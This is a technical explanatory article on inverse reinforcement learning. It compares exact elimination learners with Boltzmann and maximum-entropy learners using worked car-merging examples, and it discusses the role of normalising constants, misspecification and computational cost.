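# Exact-inference inverse reinforcement learning as an idealised learner, and how approximate learners with noisy demonstrations differ from it

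## Inferring a reward from behaviour: the problem and its terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the behaviour is observed and the reward function must be inferred. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and machine learning researchers then took it up. Economists have long studied a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved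 the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reward is generally the most succinct and transferable description of a task, because a learner that has it can compute new behaviour when the environment changes. A learner that only copies behaviour is limited to the situations in which it observed that behaviour.

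Much of the theory concerns an idealised learner whose inference is exact, meaning that it computes without error which rewards the observed behaviour supports. Researchers use this learner to choose demonstrations and to judge practical algorithms. But "exact" has two meanings, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

### Markov decision processes and linear rewards

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a self-driving car, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the actions would be steering and acceleration. "Markov" means that the next state depends only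 on the present state and action.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, and a trajectory that someone shows to a learner is a demonstration. The discounted return of a trajectory adds up its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t).$$

An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. Most of IRL leans on one further quantity, the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$. This is the expected return of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

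$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

in which the second term is the discounted worth of the best continuation, averaged over the places where the action might lead. The optimal actions in a state are those with the largest $Q^*$. Where several tie, Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent picks among them with equal probability. That looks like bookkeeping, but it affects what a learner may conclude.

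Searching over every conceivable reward function is hopeless, so researchers usually assume that the reward is linear in features:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a).$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of measurable properties, such as the car's speed and its distance from other cars, and $\theta$ is a list of weights, the reward parameters. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving to motivate this linear form. Most people can name what a good driver cares about but would struggle to write down exactly how the driver trades those things off. Linearity also simplifies the return of a trajectory $\xi$ to $\theta^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ is the discounted sum of the features along the trajectory. As Brown and Niekum note, the assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the features can be nonlinear functions of the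 state. However, the learner must be given the relevant features in advance.

### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

In Russell's statement of the problem, as Ramachandran and Amir report it, the learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. The learner must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Andrew Ng and Russell worked out the MDP version in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal and found that this set is large, a problem they called degeneracy.

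Some of the rewards consistent with the behaviour are trivial. If every reward is zero, all policies earn the same and are therefore optimal, so the zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also changes no decision. Less obviously, adding $\gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward, for any function $h$ of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is called potential-based reward shaping, and it works because the added terms cancel along any trajectory except for a contribution from the starting state.

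Ambiguity can also come from the situation. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car alone on a motorway, which keeps to its lane at the speed limit whether its designers cared mostly about safety or mostly about speed. The trade-off becomes visible when the car has to merge into a lane where there is another car, because an aggressive car cuts in front while a defensive one brakes and merges behind.

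The behavioural equivalence class of a policy is the set of reward parameters under which that policy is optimal. A learner that assumes only that the policy is optimal cannot tell these parameters apart, however often it observes the policy. The reward can also remain ambiguous when the demonstrator is imperfect. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise what remains undetermined for several kinds of data, even with infinitely many observations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity if its choices are partly random. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it asks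 for demonstrations.

Which reward a learner picks from the class may not matter if the learner only has to act in the environment where it observed the demonstrator, but the choice can matter in a new environment. Rawat and Rust stress that rewards which differ only by shaping predict the same behaviour under the original transition probabilities, but can predict different behaviour when those probabilities change.

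### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Since the evidence rarely singles out one reward, Ramachandran and Amir proposed that the learner should keep a probability distribution over rewards. It starts from a prior $P(\theta)$, which states how plausible each $\theta$ is before any observation. The prior can be flat, or it can encode a belief about the task, for instance that most states carry almost no reward and a few carry a lot. The learner also needs a likelihood $P(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$: how probable the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ would be if $\theta$ were the demonstrator's reward. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior,

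$$P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')},$$

with an integral in place of the sum when $\theta$ varies continuously.

The inference depends mostly on the likelihood. This is the learner's demonstrator model, its theory of how a reward produces behaviour, and the demonstrations don't supply it. Two learners who watch the same trajectory with the same prior can reach quite different posteriors if one treats the demonstrator as an expert and the other as a beginner.

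When the experimenter knows the true reward parameters $\theta^*$, as in a simulation, a simple way to score a posterior is the log loss, $-\log P(\theta^* \mid \mathcal{D})$. It is zero when the learner is certain of $\theta^*$ and grows without limit as the probability the learner assigns to $\theta^*$ approaches zero.

### The Boltzmann model

The commonest demonstrator model that leaves room for mistakes is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

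$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_\theta(s,a')}}.$$

$Q^*_\theta$ is the optimal action value under reward parameters $\theta$, and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random, and the demonstrations carry no information about the reward. As $\beta$ goes to infinity the demonstrator always takes a best action. In between, costly errors are rare and cheap ones common, which is roughly what one would want from a model of a competent person. The likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all the observed steps. A variant applies the same idea to entire trajectories, with $P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta \theta^\top \phi(\xi)}$. (Letters differ between papers: Ramachandran and Amir write $\alpha$ for the rationality coefficient, while in Rawat and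 Rust $\beta$ is the discount factor.)

Doubling every reward doubles every $Q^*$, which has the same effect on choices as doubling $\beta$. A value such as $\beta = 5$ therefore has a clear meaning only once the scale of the rewards is fixed.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled argument for the formula. If all we know about a person is that their choices achieve some satisfactory level of expected reward, the Boltzmann distribution is the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses. This is a good reason to use the model when nothing else is known, but much weaker evidence that people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to other plausible models of noisy choice and calls for richer accounts of bounded rationality. The Boltzmann model is still the default. It also underlies reinforcement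 learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Practitioners typically use one fixed value of $\beta$ for everybody in this training, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

### Two meanings of "exact"

Huang and colleagues use "exact-inference IRL" for a learner that works by elimination. It assumes that demonstrations are perfect. For each candidate $\theta$ it checks whether the demonstrated trajectory earns at least as much as every other trajectory possible in that environment:

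$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta^\top \phi(\xi) \ge \theta^\top \phi(\xi') \text{ for every possible } \xi', \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The learner permanently discards any candidate that fails the check. With a uniform prior, its belief after any number of demonstrations is uniform over the remaining candidates. We call this learner the elimination learner. It suits a teacher, who can count how many wrong candidates each demonstration would eliminate. But if the demonstrator makes one real mistake, the true $\theta$ fails the check, and no later demonstration can restore it.

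The other meaning of "exact" is broader. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much various human biases hamper reward inference. To keep errors in the algorithm from affecting the result, they used environments with only 64 candidate reward parameters and performed the full Bayesian update over all of them. Their learner is exact in the sense that it computes Bayes' rule without approximation, whatever demonstrator model it assumes. The resulting posterior depends on both the prior and the demonstrator model. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ can be exact in this sense, and so can a learner that expects short-sighted demonstrators.

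Elimination nearly matches a special case of this, the exact posterior for a demonstrator who never errs, but the two treat ties differently. A Boltzmann demonstrator with very large $\beta$ chooses evenly among tied actions. Under the zero reward all actions are tied, so that model gives any particular demonstration a low probability, and with each step the zero reward becomes less probable relative to rewards that predict the demonstration better. The elimination rule gives a trajectory the value 1 whenever no other trajectory has a higher return, so the zero reward survives every demonstration. If each candidate has a single best trajectory in each environment, the difference disappears.

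A learner can also be exact in one sense and approximate in the other. Huang and colleagues compare the elimination learner with several "approximate-inference" learners. One of these lowers the probability of $\theta$ exponentially with the difference in reward, measured under $\theta$, between the best trajectory and the demonstration. They observe that maximum-entropy IRL, an established algorithm for noisy demonstrators, uses the same model. This amounts to the trajectory form of the Boltzmann model. If a computer evaluates the properly normalised model without error, it obtains the exact posterior in Chan and colleagues' sense. The learner is then approximate in Huang and colleagues' sense only because it assumes a different demonstrator model.

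### Where real learners fall short

A real learner can miss the ideal because it cannot finish the computation. Evaluating the likelihood of a single candidate $\theta$ requires solving an MDP to find $Q^*_\theta$. Computing the denominator in Bayes' rule requires this across the whole space of candidates. Ramachandran and Amir avoided the denominator with a random walk that visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) states that the posterior has an analytic solution only in a few special cases. Its method fits a Gaussian distribution over the values $Q^*$ and derives the rewards from it. Here, approximate inference means any method whose output differs from the exact posterior for the same prior and demonstrator model.

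Imperfect perception and comparison are a separate problem, mainly for human learners. A robot can record a motion precisely when a person guides its arm by hand, but a passenger watching a car merge has no such record and probably cannot tell the best possible merge from a very slightly worse one. Huang and colleagues model three kinds of learner: people who have trouble comparing the total reward of two trajectories, people who cannot tell similar-looking trajectories apart, and people who group together all trajectories that follow the same strategy, such as merging behind. In their user study, examples chosen for one of these models taught people better than examples chosen for the elimination learner.

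The remaining source of error is misspecification, a difference between the demonstrator model and how the demonstrator really behaves, which more computing power cannot remove. The demonstrator may be noisier than the learner assumes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that assuming too high a $\beta$ does more damage than assuming too low a one. This is consistent with how elimination works, since a higher assumed $\beta$ makes a single slip count more heavily against the true reward. Or the demonstrator may be biased, erring in a consistent direction, as people do when they overvalue immediate rewards. Lowering $\beta$ makes a learner more cautious about such data but gives it no information about the direction of the errors. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased demonstrator as merely noisy can leave the learner worse off than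 if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior.

Theorists differ in emphasis on how much to worry about misspecified human models. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small adversarial biases with arbitrarily large effects, but they show that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the reward error grows at most linearly with the error in the human model. Experiments are needed to learn which biases people actually have, and therefore which result is the better guide.

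Because of the equivalence that Huang and colleagues noticed, a noisy demonstrator with a careful observer can lead to the same formula as a perfect demonstrator with an imprecise observer. Experimenters therefore cannot tell from a good fit to that formula whether the demonstrator was noisy or the observer was imprecise.

### Who teaches and who learns

In most of IRL, a person demonstrates and a machine learns, and the main worries are computation and misspecification. Huang and colleagues reverse these roles, so a person has to infer an autonomous car's reward from how it drives. The car can compute its own optimal trajectory, so its demonstrations contain largely no noise and the main limit is the person's perception, although the person may not expect the car to be optimal. Both roles can also be filled by algorithms. Brown and Niekum, for example, look for the smallest set of demonstrations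 that would teach a given task to an IRL learner.

A demonstrator may or may not be trying to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) find that people act differently when showing someone how to do a task than when just doing it. A literal learner treats every demonstration as ordinary behaviour, while a teacher-aware learner also draws conclusions from the teacher's choice of this example over others.

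Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difference with a robot that knows it may use the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just trying to get somewhere is equally likely to take either route, but a person who is teaching would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. So when the demonstrator keeps to the pavement, a literal robot infers that grass is probably forbidden, while a teacher-aware robot infers that it almost certainly is. If the person was only walking home, the teacher-aware robot is overconfident, even though the person made no mistake and the robot calculated correctly.

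## Theory: what exact inference over reward parameters requires

The elimination learner and the exact Boltzmann learner both apply Bayes' rule without error, but they reach different posteriors because they use different likelihoods. The likelihood also determines most of what a learner must know in advance and how much it must compute.

### Two likelihoods and two scenes

The elimination likelihood is 1 for candidates under which the demonstration is optimal and 0 for the rest. If $\Theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the set of candidates that pass this check for every demonstration, the posterior is

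$$P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta' \in \Theta_{\mathcal{D}}} P(\theta')} \quad \text{for } \theta \in \Theta_{\mathcal{D}},$$

and zero for every other $\theta$. A demonstration can remove candidates, but it cannot change the relative probability of two that survive.

Ramachandran and Amir start from single choices. Their learner observes pairs of states and actions, $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_k,a_k)$, and makes two assumptions about the demonstrator. The demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward, which excludes someone who takes random actions in order to explore. The demonstrator also follows a fixed policy, which does not change with time or with what happened earlier, so the learner may multiply the probabilities of the separate choices. With the Boltzmann model for each choice, the posterior is

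$$P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(\theta)}{P(\mathcal{D})} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_\theta(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_\theta(s_i,a')}}.$$

A merging car like the one in the study by Huang and colleagues illustrates how the two learners behave. Its reward for a trajectory is progress minus $w$ times closeness to other cars. The prior assigns probability 1/4 to each of four possible values of $w$, which are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The true value is 0.5.

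In scene 1, the car can cut in, with progress 3 and closeness 2, or merge behind, with progress 1 and closeness 0. Under the true reward, cutting in earns $3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ and merging behind earns 1, so the car cuts in. Cutting in is better whenever $3 - 2w > 1$, or $w < 1$. The elimination learner therefore keeps $w = 0$ and $w = 0.5$ and discards the other two values.

A Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ asks how probable cutting in would be under each candidate. There is only one decision, so the value of each action is simply the return of the trajectory that follows:

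$$P(\text{cut in} \mid w) = \frac{e^{3-2w}}{e^{3-2w} + e^{1}}.$$

This gives 0.881, 0.731, 0.269 and 0.119 for the four candidates. Dividing by their sum gives a posterior of 0.440, 0.366, 0.134 and 0.060. The learner assigns a higher probability to $w = 0$ than to the true value, $w = 0.5$, because a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses the better action more often when the reward difference is larger. Cutting in yields 2 more reward than merging behind under $w = 0$, but only 1 more under $w = 0.5$.

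In scene 2, cutting in adds only 0.5 progress over merging behind, and still adds 2 closeness. The car merges behind, which is optimal for any $w$ above 0.25.

| $w$ | Elimination, after scene 1 | Boltzmann, after scene 1 | Elimination, after both | Boltzmann, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.440 | 0 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 (true) | 0.5 | 0.366 | 1 | 0.395 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.134 | 0 | 0.216 |
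| 2 | 0 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.100 |

The elimination learner is now certain of the correct value. Its log loss has fallen from 1.386 under the prior to 0.693 after scene 1 and zero after scene 2, while the Boltzmann learner's has fallen from the same starting point to 1.006 and then 0.929. The Boltzmann learner has calculated correctly, but it remains uncertain because it allows for mistakes by the demonstrator. If $w$ were 0, merging behind in scene 2 would give the car only 0.5 less reward than the alternative, and a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ makes a mistake of that size 38 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 5$ would assign the true value a probability of 0.917 after the same two scenes.

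Some of the elimination learner's certainty comes from the short list of candidates. The two scenes rule out values above 1 and below 0.25, and any $w$ in between explains them equally well. If $w$ could be anything from 0 to 2, with a uniform prior, the elimination learner's posterior would be uniform between 0.25 and 1. The Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ would give that interval a probability of 0.49, up from 0.375 under the prior.

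### What the learner must know in advance

Both posteriors are correct only under conditions that the demonstrations cannot guarantee. One condition is that the candidates include the true reward. Suppose the car's true $w$ were 0.75. It would still behave the same way in both scenes, and the elimination learner would be certain of 0.5. Now add a third scene, in which cutting in gains 1.2 progress for 2 closeness. The car merges behind, but the candidate 0.5 predicts cutting in, so the learner eliminates its last candidate. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then zero, and the posterior is undefined. A Boltzmann learner never eliminates every candidate, because it gives every trajectory some probability. With more data it settles on whichever candidates come closest to predicting the behaviour, and one cannot tell from the posterior that all of them are wrong.

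The learner also needs the features that the demonstrator's reward uses. If cutting in during scene 2 would have required hard acceleration, and the car's reward penalises that, a learner without an acceleration feature would attribute the whole decision to closeness and eliminate $w = 0$, even if that were the true value. Huang and colleagues assume that their human observers know the relevant features, and leave establishing this common ground to future work.

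Knowledge of the dynamics matters because the learner compares what the demonstrator did with what else the demonstrator could have done. Suppose an observer of scene 1 wrongly believes that a gentler cut-in was possible, with progress 2.8 and closeness 1. Under $w = 0.5$ this would earn 2.3, more than the 2 the car actually earned. The elimination learner would conclude that a car with $w = 0.5$ would have taken the gentler option, and would eliminate $w = 0.5$ even though it is the true value. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) allows for unknown dynamics by also inferring the transition probabilities, which makes the inference problem larger.

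Mistakes in observation have a similar effect. If a passenger perceives the closeness of the cut-in as 5 instead of 2, only values up to 0.4 explain the cut-in. An elimination learner then permanently rules out the true value. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ assigns it probability 0.299 instead of 0.366, and later scenes can correct the error.

Exact inference also requires a planner, a procedure that finds the best behaviour for a given reward. It has to work for every candidate reward, including the wrong ones. The elimination learner only has to check whether any trajectory scores higher than the demonstration. If its planner misses a better trajectory, the learner keeps a candidate it should have discarded. The Boltzmann learner requires the actual values of the alternatives, and an error in any of them shifts the whole posterior.

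The demonstrator model must also be correct. The elimination learner has no parameter to set because it assumes the demonstrator is perfect. The Boltzmann learner needs a value for $\beta$, and the difference between 0.395 and 0.917 in the example comes entirely from that choice. Ramachandran and Amir note that one should also condition on the rationality coefficient, but they treat it as fixed for simplicity. A learner could instead put a prior on $\beta$ and infer it together with $\theta$, which would give an exact posterior over both, but only for demonstrators who follow the Boltzmann form.

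### Two normalising constants

A Boltzmann learner also has to divide twice. For the trajectory form of the model, the first division is by

$$Z(\theta) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta \theta^\top \phi(\xi')},$$

a sum over all the trajectories the demonstrator could have chosen, which becomes an integral when trajectories vary continuously. It turns the scores of the trajectories under one reward into probabilities. The second is by $P(\mathcal{D})$, a sum or integral over all the candidate rewards. Statisticians have a name for posteriors in which both are infeasible. *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012) calls them doubly intractable. (MCMC, Markov chain Monte Carlo, is the family of random-walk samplers to which Ramachandran and Amir's method belongs.) Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, apply the term to robots that learn from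 people.

The two constants are easy to confuse, but only $P(\mathcal{D})$ can safely be left out. It is the same for every $\theta$, so a method that only compares candidates doesn't need it. $Z(\theta)$ differs between candidates. In scene 1 it is 22.8, 10.1, 3.7 and 3.1 for the four values of $w$. It is largest for $w = 0$ because both trajectories score well when closeness is not penalised. A learner that doesn't divide by $Z(\theta)$ counts these high scores as evidence for $w = 0$, and its belief becomes 0.696, 0.256, 0.035 and 0.013, instead of 0.440, 0.366, 0.134 and 0.060.

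The unnormalised answer also depends on irrelevant features of the scene. Suppose that traffic is dense in scene 1, so both options have one more unit of closeness. The car's choice is the same, and so is the exact posterior, because it depends only on differences between the options. But the unnormalised learner now gives $w = 0$ a probability of 0.809. In scene 2, if merging behind has progress 1 and closeness 0 again, its raw score is $e^1$ under every candidate, so the unnormalised learner learns nothing from a demonstration that was enough for the elimination learner to determine $w$.

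In Hoegerman and Losey's illustration, leaving out $Z(\theta)$ reverses the conclusion. A person shows a robot at what angle $s$ to hold a cup, between 0 (horizontal) and $\pi/2$ (vertical). One candidate reward, $-5(s+1)$, is highest when the cup is horizontal, and the other, $-(\pi/2 - s)$, is highest when it is vertical. The first reward is never above $-5$, while the second is never below about $-1.6$. If $\beta$ is 1, the two rewards are equally likely beforehand and the person demonstrates a horizontal cup, exact inference gives the horizontal reward a probability of 0.95, while a learner that ignores $Z(\theta)$ gives it 0.03. Hoegerman and Losey find that as $\beta$ grows, a robot that ignores $Z(\theta)$ learns to hold the cup vertically whatever the person shows it.

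Ramachandran and Amir's notation makes the same mistake easy. They write the likelihood with a factor $1/Z$, describe $Z$ as "the appropriate normalizing constant", and then merge it with $P(\mathcal{D})$ into a single constant $Z'$. They say that computing $Z'$ is hard but that their sampler needs only ratios of posterior densities. $P(\mathcal{D})$ cancels in such a ratio, but the denominators of the separate choices don't, because they contain $Q^*$, which depends on the reward. The omission also affects their main theoretical result, that for a uniform prior on suitably small rewards, the number of steps the sampler needs grows only polynomially with the number of states. The proof drops "the normalizing constant" and takes $\beta \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i)$ as the log density. Read literally, it establishes fast sampling from the distribution without those denominators, which is not the exact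 posterior. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues write the denominators out in full.

The same problem arises in later work on agents with many tasks. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, reuse an agent's past experience by working out which task each trajectory would have been a good attempt at. In their two-task example, one task has larger rewards than the other. Assigning each trajectory to the task under which it earns the most puts every trajectory in the task with larger rewards, whereas subtracting $\log Z$ from the return first assigns each to the correct task. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, study forward-backward representations, a more recent method that infers a reward from a demonstration without this correction. They prove that there is an environment in which the method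 imitates one optimal policy with a different one because of an error in the inference, even if it has learned the best policy for every reward.

Leaving out $Z(\theta)$ does no harm if it is constant. Hoegerman and Losey claim that, when the reward is linear and $\theta$ has length 1, this happens only if the feature vectors of the possible trajectories form a sphere centred at zero. That condition is too strong, because an evenly filled ball centred at zero would also work, as would any distribution of features that looks the same from every direction. Real tasks rarely have this symmetry. The car's closeness, for example, is never negative.

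### Is the maximum entropy model the same thing?

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the trajectory form of the Boltzmann model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They wanted a distribution over paths whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions satisfy this condition, but most of them also favour some paths for reasons unrelated to the features. The one with maximum entropy does not, and it has the form $e^{\theta^\top \phi(\xi)}/Z(\theta)$, where the scale of $\theta$ absorbs the rationality coefficient.

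Huang and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, equate this distribution with one of their models of a human observer, which they call "probabilistic reward-based". If $\xi_\theta$ is the best trajectory under $\theta$, the observer's score for a candidate is

$$e^{-\lambda\left(\theta^\top \phi(\xi_\theta) - \theta^\top \phi(\xi)\right)}.$$

The score is $e^{\lambda \theta^\top \phi(\xi)}$ multiplied by $e^{-\lambda \theta^\top \phi(\xi_\theta)}$. The second factor does not depend on the demonstration $\xi$, so, as a function of $\xi$, the score is proportional to the first factor.

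For a fixed $\theta$, the two models differ only by a factor that is the same for every trajectory $\xi$, so normalising makes their distributions over trajectories identical. Inference instead compares values of $\theta$ for a fixed demonstration, and the factor varies with $\theta$ because it depends on the best available return, which in scene 1 is 3, 2, 1 and 1 for the four candidates. The equivalence therefore carries over to the posterior only if both models keep their normalisers. Huang and colleagues left theirs out of the experiments, noting in a footnote that normalising had produced very similar results.

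With $\beta = \lambda = 1$, scene 1 has three different answers, depending on what the learner divides by:

| $w$ | Divide by $Z$ (exact) | Divide by the largest term (Huang and colleagues) | Divide by nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.440 | 0.399 | 0.696 |
| 0.5 (true) | 0.366 | 0.399 | 0.256 |
| 1.5 | 0.134 | 0.147 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.013 |

The middle column subtracts the best return in the exponent, which amounts to replacing the sum $Z(\theta)$ with its largest term. Hoegerman and Losey describe robot-learning algorithms that use this approximation. They prove that the error disappears as $\beta$ goes to infinity, provided each reward has a single best trajectory. For moderate $\beta$ the error can be noticeable. In the cup example with $\beta = 1$, the approximation gives the horizontal reward 0.83 instead of the exact 0.95.

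Normalising might make little difference in a driving study because the ratio of $Z(\theta)$ to its largest term can be similar across candidate rewards. With $N$ possible trajectories, this ratio is between 1 and $N$. In scene 1 it is 1.14 for two of the candidates and 1.37 for the others, so replacing $Z(\theta)$ with its largest term misstates their relative probability by at most about 20 per cent. The ratio can vary much more when many trajectories are near-optimal under one reward and few are under another.

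Huang and colleagues' version is perhaps best thought of as a softened elimination rule. It gives $w = 0$ and $w = 0.5$ the same score in scene 1 because cutting in is optimal under both, and the score doesn't depend on how much better cutting in is than the alternatives. As $\lambda$ grows, the version converges to the elimination likelihood, including when actions tie.

### Scoring actions or whole trajectories

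Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood compares actions within each state, while Ziebart and colleagues' compares whole paths. The two are the same when there is only one decision, as in the two merging scenes, but can differ when there are two or more.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, and the other two share a road out of A and divide later. The maximum entropy model gives each route probability one third. In the action-level model, the driver first chooses between two equally good roads, so the separate route gets one half and the others a quarter each. The action-level model also gives the same routes different probabilities when they are driven from B to A, and its most probable policy need not be the best one. Researchers working on sequence models had met the effect before and call it label bias.

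The trajectory-level model also depends, awkwardly, on what counts as a separate trajectory. Suppose the car in scene 1 can merge behind in two ways, braking early or late, with identical features. If the first decision is between cutting in and holding back, nothing changes in the action-level model, because holding back is still worth 1. In the trajectory-level model, holding back now has twice the weight, so cutting in is more surprising and counts as stronger evidence against a high $w$. The posterior moves from 0.440, 0.366, 0.134 and 0.060 to 0.498, 0.364, 0.098 and 0.040, even though inference is exact in both cases and the car's observed behaviour is the same.

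Random transitions cause a further problem for the path-based model. Ziebart and colleagues give an exact maximum entropy distribution for environments with random transitions, but say that computing it is generally intractable. They instead use an approximation that assumes the randomness has limited effect on behaviour. It weights each action by the average of the exponentiated returns that might follow. Suppose that cutting in earns 3 if the gap stays open and 0 if it closes, with equal chances, and that merging behind earns 1.5 for certain. The expected returns are equal, so an action-level Boltzmann driver with $\beta = 1$ takes each option half the time. The approximate path model predicts cutting in 70 per cent of the time, because $(e^3 + e^0)/2$ is about 10.5 and $e^{1.5}$ is about 4.5. A learner that uses this model expects drivers to favour risk, so it may wrongly infer that a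 driver who doesn't is averse to something else. A later formulation, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by letting each action depend only on what has already happened. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

Ziebart and colleagues tested which likelihood better describes people's behaviour, using the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They fitted both models to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403. The most probable route under the maximum entropy path model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action-level model. The average log probability of a route was $-6.85$ under the path model and $-7.91$ under the action-level model, a substantial difference that makes a typical route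 nearly three times as probable under the path model. This favours the path model for drivers who know the roads and can plan a whole trip in a setting with little randomness. However, the drivers' true rewards are unknown, so the comparison can't show which model recovers $\theta$ better.

### What the computation costs

In the action-level model, computing $Q^*_\theta$ from the reward means solving a separate planning problem for each candidate $\theta$. Computing the reward from $Q^*$ takes little computation, since it requires only a single application of the Bellman equation. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues point out that the original Bayesian algorithm may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times in one inference, and they build their sampler around computing rewards from $Q^*$ instead.

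The trajectory-level model looks worse, since the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. In an environment with two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action, there are $4^{30}$ trajectories of 30 steps, about $10^{18}$. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the end. They start with $Z_s = 1$ for every final state and repeatedly compute

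$$Z_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{r_\theta(s)} Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a}.$$

This recursion resembles the Bellman equation, but it sums over actions instead of taking the maximum. With 10 states, each step takes 40 multiplications, so 30 steps take 1,200. The recursion was fast enough for a road network of more than 300,000 segments, although Ziebart and colleagues also restricted the model to reasonably good paths to save time. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents an exact algorithm for the model, and this algorithm learns rewards better than the approximate ones. "Exact" here refers to the likelihood, which Ziebart and colleagues use to find the single most likely $\theta$ rather than a posterior. The method also needs a finite set of states. A robot arm moves continuously, so there is no finite table of states to fill in, and $Z(\theta)$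 is an integral over all possible motions.

The remaining cost is the sum or integral over rewards. For the elimination learner this is a question of geometry. With a linear reward, each alternative trajectory $\xi'$ contributes one inequality,

$$\theta^\top \left(\phi(\xi) - \phi(\xi')\right) \ge 0,$$

which cuts the space of reward parameters in half along a plane through the origin. Brown and Niekum describe the surviving rewards as an intersection of such half-spaces. If the prior is uniform over a box, the surviving region is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the normalising constant is its volume. Any probability the learner might want, such as the chance that the car will cut in on some new occasion, is a ratio of two such volumes.

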